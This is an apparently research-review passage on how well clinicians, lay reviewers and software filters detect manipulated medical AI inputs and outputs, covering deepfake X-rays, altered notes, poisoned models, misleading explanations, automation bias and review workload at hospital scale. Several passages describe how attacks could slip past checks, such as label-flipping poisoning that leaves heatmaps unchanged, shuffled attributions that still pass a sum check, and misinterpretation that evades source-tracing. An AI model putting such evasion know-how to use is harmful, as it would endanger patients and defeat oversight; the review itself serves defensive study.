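The 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed that any of the images were fake, but it is often misread as the share of fake images they found. The phrase "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images" in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher, is easy to misread this way. Chingarande (2026) makes the mistake in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, writing that the radiologists identified 41% of the synthetic images without prompting. He also describes all 264 images as synthetic. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, an article for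 health journalists, correctly gives the figure as seven of 17 radiologists.

The misreading makes unprompted reviewers look better than they probably were. Ten radiologists reported no fakes, so the group could have found at most 41% of them, and only if the other seven had spotted every one. A radiologist who noticed only a few would still have counted among the seven, so the true detection rate was probably much lower. The abstract does not report that rate.

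The 75% is the share of all images, real and fake, that were judged correctly, so it is not a detection rate either. In a set that is half fake, a group could reach 75% by finding 75% of the fakes and accepting 75% of the real images, or by finding 55% of the fakes and accepting 95% of the real images. Guessing would give 50%. Calculated the same way, the five mammogram readers averaged 64% before training.

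According to RSNA, individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Accuracy was not linked to years of experience, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others. Four language models were no more dependable, with accuracy between 56% and 85% on the same images, according to the abstract. Even the model that had made the fakes did not detect all of them.

Tordjman describes the fakes as "too perfect", with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures. These signs can help a reviewer when the whole image is fake, but they are less useful when someone has changed one small area of a real X-ray, because the surrounding bones are real.

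### Newer fakes and a second reader

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fakes. With each image, they saw the patient's age, sex and disease, and a relevant finding from a radiology report. They did not know how many of the images were fake.

The reviewers found 45.0% of the fakes and accepted 92.4% of the real images. Detection varied from 30.2% to 63.5% depending on how the researchers made the fakes. The patient details probably helped little, because they fitted the fake images as well as the real ones. The same would be true in a hospital if someone altered an image to fit the patient's record.

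The four radiologists often disagreed about which images were fake, which suggests that a second reviewer could help. A single radiologist found, on average, 34% of the harder-to-detect type of fake, which made up half the total. The reported level of agreement implies that two radiologists working separately would find about 54% if either could flag an image. False alarms would also rise, from 7.6% to as much as 15%.

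Other studies produced both better and worse results. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a detection rate of about 75% in one test. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers found 51.9% of synthetic CT images, no better than guessing, and again experience made no clear difference to overall accuracy. The studies used different images and programs, so their results don't show whether reviewers are getting better or worse over time.

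Looking at an image is an unreliable check, so hospitals also need a way to confirm where it came from. Tordjman's team recommends attaching a cryptographic signature when a technologist takes the X-ray. Software calculates this code from the image and a secret key, and the code no longer matches if anyone changes the image. An administrator with no medical training could then hold any image whose signature fails.

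A signature made at the scanner would also expose some changes that the input check described earlier would miss. If someone changes an image before it reaches the hospital's archive, the archived copy will match the one the model used. The signature wouldn't help if the image was already false when the scanner signed it, or if nobody checked the signature.

### Altered documents and records

The closest test on written documents used doctors' notes excusing students from exams. Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, asked adults recruited online to imagine they were teaching assistants checking such notes. Each person saw three original notes and three in which the researchers had changed details such as the patient's name, the date or the diagnosis. The researchers had warned them that AI might have altered some notes. They used only alterations that left no visible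 damage elsewhere on the page.

The 116 people in the final analysis flagged 35.9% of the altered notes and about 44% of the originals. They may have flagged the originals more often partly because these were sample templates from the internet, some with placeholder names such as John Doe. An altered note with a realistic name could easily have looked more genuine than its original.

The table compares this result with those of the image studies that give separate figures for false and genuine items. In all of them, readers judged authenticity and saw no explanation.

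| Study | Readers | Material | False items found | Genuine items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* | 10 | CT images | 52% | 67% |
| Zhou and colleagues, before training | 5 radiologists | Mammograms | 46% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 45% | 92% |
| Yadav and Yadav | 116 lay people | Doctors' notes | 36% | 56% |

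Excuse notes differ from hospital records, and a teaching assistant can't check a note with the doctor's surgery that issued it. An administrator reviewing a prediction has a large advantage because they can look up the original entry. But the study does suggest that careful reading is a poor way to find a changed detail, such as the false haemoglobin of 13.

One search of the preprint server arXiv found no test of clinicians reviewing altered health records, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. Research on this type of manipulation has focused on software. Chang and colleagues, for example, describe an attack in which typing errors too slight to notice made a program worse at assigning diagnosis codes. A clinician who read the note would probably understand it correctly and could notice the wrong code, just as a radiologist could notice a diagnosis that didn't match the image.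 If someone had changed the diagnosis in the note itself, the code would match the note, and the clinician would have no mismatch to notice.

Manipulated language models present a different problem because the reviewer reads text that the model wrote. An attacker can change a model's medical advice, as shown by the medical models that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. None of the reader studies described here tested whether reviewers would notice such a change, or whether a fluent rationale would make them less likely to.

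### What the reader studies can't show

A reviewer at a verification layer has a different task from the people in these experiments. In most of the tests, at least half the images were false. Manipulated cases in a hospital would presumably be rare, and people may look less carefully for something they almost never see. The researchers also usually asked directly whether an item was genuine, while a reviewer decides whether to release a prediction and may never think about whether the image is real. The phases in which radiologists did not know about the fakes were closer to ordinary work, and few radiologists noticed anything then.

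None of these studies showed readers a prediction with an explanation, so Nwadike and colleagues' suggestion that a misplaced heatmap would alert a radiologist to a poisoned model remains untested. The suggestion is more plausible for a poisoned model or added noise than for a false tumour, because a heatmap over the tumour might make the radiologist more confident that it was real.

The experiments could also underestimate how well reviewers detect manipulation. The readers in the mammogram study and in Wang and colleagues' study judged each image without the patient's earlier scans. If someone removes a tumour from a mammogram, the image may look normal by itself, but not beside last month's mammogram, which shows the tumour. Clinicians can also examine the patient or repeat the test. How much these additional checks would improve detection is unknown.

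No study tested administrators. The lay people who read the excuse notes are the nearest substitute, but they lacked an administrator's knowledge of hospital systems. The radiologists' results are not a good estimate of how well administrators would review medical images, because an administrator without clinical training would be even less likely to spot a false tumour.

### Has a review step faced a real attack?

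None of the works in this section documents a case of a hospital's review step catching or missing a deliberate attack on a clinical prediction. Tordjman, quoted by Blum, says hackers already steal patients' data and may inject fake medical data in future. Chingarande writes that nobody knows how common fabricated clinical data is. He illustrates the danger with an invented case in which attackers add 47 false images to a hospital's archive. A radiologist reads six of them, and one leads to an unnecessary biopsy. The hospital learns of the attack weeks later from a cybersecurity review, not from the radiologist.

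His article is a conceptual analysis, not a count of incidents. Finding out whether a real case exists would require a systematic search of incident databases, regulators' reports and news archives, and these works don't amount to one. Even such a search could miss successful attacks. Chingarande warns that the ability to detect fabricated data may lag behind the ability to make it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

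Attacks that reviewers stop may be just as hard to find in the records. If nobody traces how the false haemoglobin value got into the readmission patient's record, the reviewer will have stopped an attack without anyone knowing it had happened.

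## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

In experiments, explanations have rarely helped clinicians reject a wrong prediction, and misleading explanations have made their decisions worse. Most of these experiments concern ordinary errors, or faults that researchers planted but did not try to hide. They are therefore only indirect evidence about manipulation. The reviewer's task is similar, but an attacker can choose an error that looks right, such as the false haemoglobin of 13.

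The rate at which reviewers detect ordinary errors probably overstates how often they would catch manipulation by someone who knows what they look for. Failures to detect errors are easier to generalise from, because reviewers who miss a fault that the explanation plainly shows are unlikely to catch one that someone has deliberately hidden.

### Heatmaps over the wrong part of the X-ray

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how clinicians respond when an AI model's fault is openly displayed, in a randomised experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For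 each patient, the participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

The clinicians read two cases without AI and six with it. Three of those six used predictions from a standard model, and the other three used predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see a heatmap as well.

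When the age-biased model predicted pneumonia, its heatmap revealed the bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The table shows the clinicians' accuracy, with each figure calculated from their unaided accuracy and the reported change from it.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73.0% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 75.9% |
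| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, though this recovery could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2 points). They may have done slight harm or undone more than half the damage, but they are unlikely to have undone all of it.

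This experiment comes close to testing the suggestion of Nwadike and colleagues that a heatmap over the breastbone would alert a radiologist to a poisoned model. In both cases, the model is at fault and the heatmap marks bone when it should mark lung. Jabbour's participants were not radiologists, who might react more strongly to a misplaced heatmap. But the heatmap did show the fault, so the weak point was the second part of the detection rate, whether reviewers notice a visible fault and act on it. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Here, they had to work out that the colour over the bones meant the model was using the patient's age, and then that its pneumonia prediction should be given little weight.

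The results also show why average accuracy is a poor way to judge a verification layer. With heatmaps, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points when they saw the standard model's predictions and fell 9.1 points when they saw those of the biased models. Their average accuracy would rise if fewer than about a third of predictions were biased (4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1)). A hospital's clinicians could therefore improve overall while the explanations gave almost no protection to patients with biased predictions.

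### Judging a model by its answers

People may pay more attention to a model's answers than to its explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold models for identifying animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with each model's predictions and heatmaps explaining them, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some models were sound and others had faults of kinds that arise unintentionally, so the study provides evidence about ordinary errors.

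One faulty model had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. Most testers said its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model, and some still recommended it. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three types of heatmap tested, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Testers rated a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures lower, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and they judged it overwhelmingly by its predictions.

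They were sensible to rely on the predictions, because the heatmaps would have revealed little about the wrong labels. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures for a model that distinguishes birds from dogs. They compared heatmaps of the same picture from two models, one that had learned the picture's correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the heatmap method. Someone could therefore poison a model by changing labels and leave its heatmaps looking much the same.

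A tester who knows dogs can see that a model has called a poodle a beagle, but an administrator cannot tell by looking at a risk score whether it is right. If people find faulty models mainly by noticing wrong answers, administrators will struggle to spot faulty risk scores even when the explanation contains a clue.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave clinicians false explanations without telling them the explanations were false. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that most influenced each dose. Eight clinicians took part, four with one to three years' experience and four with at least four years.

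In the main study, the clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first by themselves, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. Their average error, measured against reference doses set by three specialists, was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. Only the last error was significantly lower than when they worked alone, but the drop from 1.01 to 0.89 could be due to chance. Junior clinicians accounted for most of the improvement.

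He and colleagues repeated the procedure for 10 cases with faulty explanations. They kept the AI's doses but shuffled the explanations so that a factor appeared with another factor's contribution. Experts checked that none of the resulting items described a rare but plausible clinical situation. With these explanations, the earlier benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm. Junior clinicians were particularly susceptible.

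The study did not measure how many clinicians noticed the fault. The result is also harder to interpret because the benefit score combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who recognised a nonsensical explanation and sensibly became less confident might still have scored lower. The study included eight clinicians and 10 cases, so its result is best read as a warning that a bad explanation can lead clinicians to make worse use of a sound recommendation.

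An attacker who tampered with the display could do something similar. In the readmission example, the true attributions are +1.0 for earlier admissions, +0.4 for days in hospital and +0.6 for haemoglobin. The attacker might shuffle them to +0.4, +0.6 and +1.0. They would still add up to 2.0, so they would pass the check that the attributions match the score. Running the explanation again would reveal the change, but a clinician might not notice it, because anaemia is a believable main reason for readmission.

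The sound explanations in the insulin study raise a different concern, because He and colleagues had adjusted their method to make its explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood glucose after lunch had risen after his lunchtime insulin fell from 6 units to 3, yet the original explanation gave this as a reason for a lower dose. The adjusted version gave it as a reason for a higher dose. Specialists rated 74.3% of items in the final explanations fully correct, compared with 52.5% in the original ones.

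Adjusting explanations towards medical sense makes them more sensible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If a poisoned model really did lower a patient's dose, an adjusted explanation might hide the odd behaviour that could have revealed the manipulation. A hospital that uses explanations to look for manipulation should therefore keep an unadjusted version for the people who investigate doubtful cases.

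Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar imbalance in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Li and Yin (2024) found that lay participants in most tasks did not notice that the explanations had been manipulated.

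In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a language model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Physicians gave a diagnosis, saw the model's answer and tried again, then saw its reasoning and tried a third time. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, or was worse. The size of the effect is unknown because the confidence intervals are very wide, and an unchanged diagnosis could also come from a physician who had rightly ignored the model. Physicians tended to rate the biased answers less favourably, which suggests that some doubted them but could not use those doubts to reach a better diagnosis.

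### Automation bias

Automation bias may explain much of this. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the product's suggestions, which placed each mammogram in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

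| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a correct suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The incorrect suggestions simply gave the wrong category, and the experiment did not compare different explanations. However, it began with a run of correct suggestions, which resembles the situation in a hospital where a model may have been reliable for months before anyone tampers with it. An attacker then benefits from the trust people developed while the model was working properly.

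Reviewers' trust in the model is hard to discourage because it usually helps them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made them far more likely to reach the right decision, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI. Telling reviewers to distrust the model would reduce the harm from incorrect support, but it would also reduce the benefit from correct support. According to the review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations do not consistently reduce this automation bias, and they can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

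Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they chose. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since many participants never looked at the advice, the harm to the scores of those who did may have been greater than the average difference between the groups.

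The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It shows that physicians can be vulnerable to automation bias even when they aren't required to use the AI. It had no group of physicians without AI training, so it can't show whether the training gave partial protection.

### Advice that someone steered towards harm

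Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint with the most direct evidence on manipulated advice. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as severe brain injury) with AI advice attached, and deliberately steered some of the advice towards a harmful choice. Physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the decisions the researchers had targeted, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

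Only 2 of the 225 physicians realised that someone had manipulated the advice, but in about half of the targeted decisions the physician did not make the harmful choice. As with a poisoned model, reviewers could protect some patients without knowing why the advice was wrong, but nearly all of the manipulation would have gone unreported.

Hudes's article is an opinion piece and the preprint has not been peer reviewed, so the figures need confirmation. Still, hard cases alone could not explain the rise from 2.0% to 49.4% between sound and steered advice, unless the two sets of decisions differed greatly in difficulty. Hudes does not report a comparison of advice with and without an explanation, which a hospital would need before relying on explanations to stop such an attack.

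### What clinicians caught in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports how many errors reviewers removed and how many they left in, figures that the other studies mostly lack. In this trial in a paediatric emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from a template or drafted by a language model that the hospital ran itself. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians checked and edited the drafts before signing them.

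Clinicians caught 24 of the model's 44 errors, but the rate differed greatly between the two types of error. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had wrongly expanded (27%). The errors arose in real work, and the researchers had not planted them.

A misread abbreviation may be hard to catch because the abbreviation really is in the record. Suppose a doctor writes "PE" for physical examination and the model expands it to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A reviewer who looks for the source will find "PE" and may be satisfied. The same search exposes an invented statement, because it has no source. The earlier advice to trace each claim to a passage therefore works much better against invention than against misinterpretation, which gives an attacker reason to prefer misinterpretation.

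Clinicians had changed 48 of the 58 AI drafts, so most documents showed signs of careful review. Yesil points out that a count of edits doesn't measure the errors left behind, and recommends comparing the original drafts with the final versions to find them. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records to be serious. The study is therefore better evidence of which errors people notice than of how often missed errors hurt patients. It covered one hospital department, and Yesil's article summarizes an October 2026 preprint.

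### Why some reviewers did better

Some physicians overcome bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. The recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex treatment decisions and one of three types of advice.

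Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the AI. Following every good recommendation would account for only 31.8 of the 56.3 percentage points, so at least 36% of poor recommendations must have ended in an optimal decision. The true share is higher if physicians also rejected some good recommendations. But this comparison with always following the AI does not show that physicians did better than they would have without it.

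The form of advice mattered. Physicians given less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the optimal treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. A definite recommendation may be easier to reject because the physician has something specific to disagree with.

The table compares the recent studies. Only the first concerns advice that researchers deliberately steered towards harm in order to imitate manipulation.

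| Study | Participants and task | Fault | Result with wrong advice | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudes | 225 physicians, neurocritical-care cases | Manipulated advice | 2 physicians detected it; 49.4% of targeted decisions were harmful | No comparison reported |
| NEJM Clinician | 44 AI-trained physicians, 6 written cases | Planted errors | Significantly lower diagnostic scores | No comparison reported |
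| He and colleagues | 8 clinicians, insulin doses in 10 cases | Planted: shuffled explanations, unchanged doses | No detection rate | Benefit shrank or reversed, especially for juniors |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students, diagnosis | Misleading explanations | Significantly lower accuracy | Correct explanations brought no significant gain |
| *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* | Physicians, rare blood diseases | Biased answers | Second attempts often no better, or worse | Showing the reasoning did not reduce the effect |
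| Yesil | Clinicians editing 58 discharge drafts | Ordinary errors | Caught 82% of unsupported additions and 27% of wrong expansions | No comparison reported |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 critical-care physicians, 6 sepsis decisions | Ordinary errors | 56.3% optimal, against 31.8% by always following the AI | Less prescriptive advice gave 42.9% |

Expertise is one likely reason for the different results. The sepsis physicians were specialists who could work out a treatment for themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer risk assessment with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were also much less prone to automation bias. The sample was small and the cases were text descriptions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the mammogram and insulin studies. This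 is discouraging for administrators, who have less clinical training than any of these groups.

Administrators may do better when they can check an answer against something in front of them. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested lay people on radiology reports. When both the readers and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the correct answer. The study attributes this to explanations prompting people to reflect on their own decisions. This is the clearest result in favour of explanations here, and it comes from people without medical training. However, they were interpreting a written report, which is easier to reread than a risk score is to recalculate.

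Other favourable results are weaker evidence that explanations help people catch errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped participants judge whether a patient had the infection, but the pilot included only cases in which the AI was right. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy in those cases, but could lower it when the AI is wrong.

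Heatmaps have a weaker record, even when the AI's advice is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The chest X-ray explanation card described earlier, which named a place and a sign to look for, did lead readers to examine the image for longer. Directing reviewers to independent evidence seems more promising than showing them what influenced the model, but no trial here compares the two on manipulated cases.

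The same systematic review describes a study that compared three kinds of explanation in 118 non-experts. Counterfactual explanations show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants understood them better than the other two kinds, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. More trust helps only if the prediction deserves it, so this result is no reason to expect that counterfactual explanations help people detect manipulation better.

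Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most evaluations measure understanding, trust and performance. They narrowed 13,860 search results to 82 user studies. Of the 274 papers on healthcare applications they examined at the last stage, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. A hospital choosing an explanation for a verification layer can therefore find more evidence on whether staff will like it than on whether it will lead them to reject a wrong prediction.

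### The NHS patient with someone else's illnesses

A reviewer can also notice a fault and still let it through. The newsletter rationals describes a case from London in summer 2025 in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* A healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned an entry in his record.

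The entry was a summary written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. According to the summary, he had chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes the year before. It also listed medicines and doses. He had actually gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention. The summary also gave an invented hospital, with an address on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

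An NHS representative said the practice made limited use of supervised AI and called the episode "a one-off case of human error". A medical summariser, whose job is to condense incoming documents for the patient's record, had spotted problems in the draft but was then distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The newsletter's sources were an anonymous patient and the NHS statement, and its account gives no indication that anyone had manipulated the summary.

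If the NHS account is right, a better explanation would not have helped, because the reviewer had already found the errors and the failure came when the record was released. A verification layer could prevent this mistake by withdrawing a draft as soon as a reviewer marks a fault in it, leaving only the corrected version to save. The false record stayed in use until the nurse looked at it with the patient, who could tell her that he had never had the disease.

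## Can review work at hospital volume?

If attacks are rare, a hospital that has people review every prediction will delay hundreds of sound ones for each attack it catches. Software can reduce the number of predictions people review, but some attacks will then never reach a reviewer. Reviewers would probably also do worse in a busy hospital than in experiments, because people tend to miss rare things and rely more on AI when rushed.

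### Ten attacks in 10,000 predictions

Suppose a hospital's models make 10,000 predictions, and someone has manipulated 10 of them. This attack rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the reviewer performs like the average of the five radiologists in the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues. Before training, those radiologists found an average of 46% of the altered images and flagged 17.2% of the real ones, counting "unsure" as a flag.

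attacks caught = 10 × 0.46 = 4.6

sound cases held = 9,990 × 0.172 = about 1,720

The reviewer catches about 5 attacks, but only about 1 in 370 holds is a real attack. For half of the holds to be real attacks at the same detection rate, the reviewer could hold only about 5 of the 9,990 sound cases.

Accurate software has the same problem, as the earlier calculation for altered X-rays showed. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to measuring AI performance in medical imaging, gives the example of an approved program that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. The program finds 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of the program's alarms are false.

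Reviewing 10,000 predictions takes about 620 hours of staff time if each review takes 2 minutes and following up each hold takes 10 minutes. That is the work of about four full-time staff if the predictions cover a month, or nearly 80 if they cover a day. Staff spend about 135 hours for each attack caught.

The time AI saves elsewhere is unlikely to make up for the time spent on review. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. AI support saved them 1.5 seconds per X-ray, or about 7.8 hours in total, and only on X-rays where the AI found nothing. A separate 2-minute review of each prediction would have taken more than 620 hours.

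### What a software filter gains and loses

A hospital could have software screen the predictions and send only suspicious ones to a reviewer. Suppose the software flags 77% of manipulated cases and 23% of sound ones. These assumed rates are based on the 77% accuracy of the best SHAP-based detector on intensive-care records. They are optimistic, because that detector was trained on the kind of attack it was tested on.

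The filter sends the reviewer 7.7 of the 10 attacks and about 2,300 sound cases. The reviewer catches 46% of those attacks, or 3.5, and holds about 395 of the sound cases. The table compares this with two other arrangements, including one in which the hospital holds any case that either the filter or the reviewer flags.

| Arrangement | Cases the reviewer reads | Attacks caught | Sound cases held | Share of holds that are attacks |
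|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 10,000 | 4.6 | 1,718 | 1 in 375 |
| Filter first, reviewer sees only flagged cases | 2,305 | 3.5 | 395 | 1 in 113 |
| Hold if either one flags | 7,695 | 8.8 | 3,621 | 1 in 414 |

Putting the filter first cuts the reviewer's reading by 77% and the total time from about 620 hours to 143. It also lowers the detection rate from 46% to 35%, because both the filter and the reviewer have to flag an attack. With the weaker anomaly detector, which was 66% accurate on the same records, the reviewer would read about 3,400 cases and catch 3 attacks.

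Holding every case that either one flags catches the most attacks, but it would put a prediction on hold for more than a third of all patients. A hospital might accept that for a few high-risk decisions, such as changes to dangerous drugs.

All these results depend on the assumption that the filter and the reviewer make independent errors. If the filter missed only attacks that the reviewer would also have missed, the hospital would still catch 4.6 attacks with the filter first. If the reviewer would have caught all 2.3 attacks that the filter missed, the total would fall to 2.3.

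The filter and the reviewer are likely to make the same errors when both rely on the explanation. Both could miss a heatmap altered to look normal, the kind of attack that *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* warns of. Holding every case that either one flags would then catch fewer than 8.8 attacks, and possibly only 7.7. A filter that compares data with its source would share fewer errors with the reviewer.

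Reviewing a random 5% of the unflagged cases adds about 385 cases to the reviewer's work and catches only one more attack in every 190,000 predictions. The main use of such a sample is to show, over time, whether the filter is missing a common type of fault.

The reviewer may also treat a flag from the filter as advice. *The message matters*, a paper on software that marks suspicious areas of mammograms, reports that changing the software's recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers. A hospital should therefore test the wording of its flags as well as the filter's accuracy.

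### Rare faults and hurried reviewers

The borrowed 46% detection rate may be too high for a hospital, where attacks would be much rarer than in the mammogram test. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

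Radiologists show the same effect in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's breast screening over nine months. They added them slowly enough that the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting of about three hours.

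| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screening work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The difference between the two settings in how many healthy cases were flagged could be due to chance. The settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. They attribute the misses to a change in how much evidence people require. Someone who rarely sees a target becomes less willing to report a doubtful one and stops searching sooner.

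The study concerned real cancers, not manipulation or errors by AI, so it gives only a rough idea of how far the borrowed rates might fall. If detection and false alarms both dropped in the same proportion as in the table, the reviewer would catch 3.7 of the 10 attacks instead of 4.6, and hold about 1,270 sound cases. The effect could be larger, since the assumed attack rate is a tenth of the cancer rate in the screening work.

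Time pressure makes reviewers rely more on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half the images in each round.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Time limits didn't make this more frequent, but made the resulting errors larger. All the AI's mistakes were ordinary errors.

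One way to measure such influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight runs from 0, when the person ignores the advice, to 1, when they adopt it completely. Suppose a clinician privately puts the readmission patient's risk at 62%, then sees the falsified prediction of 43%. With a weight of 0.54, the average in a study of general practitioners that Rosbach and colleagues cite, the clinician's final estimate would be about 52%, and the patient would still get follow-up. With any weight above 0.63, the estimate would fall below the 50% threshold for follow-up. The pathology experts gave the AI nearly as much influence as their own first estimates, and more when time was short, so a hurried reviewer's estimate could fall that low.

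Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. An administrator who can't estimate the risk independently has neither of these protections against relying on it too much.

None of these studies measured what a long run of false alarms does to a reviewer. At 20 holds a day, a reviewer working alone would encounter a real attack about once every 19 working days, and might never learn which hold was correct. The findings on rare targets suggest that this reviewer would gradually require stronger evidence before holding anything.

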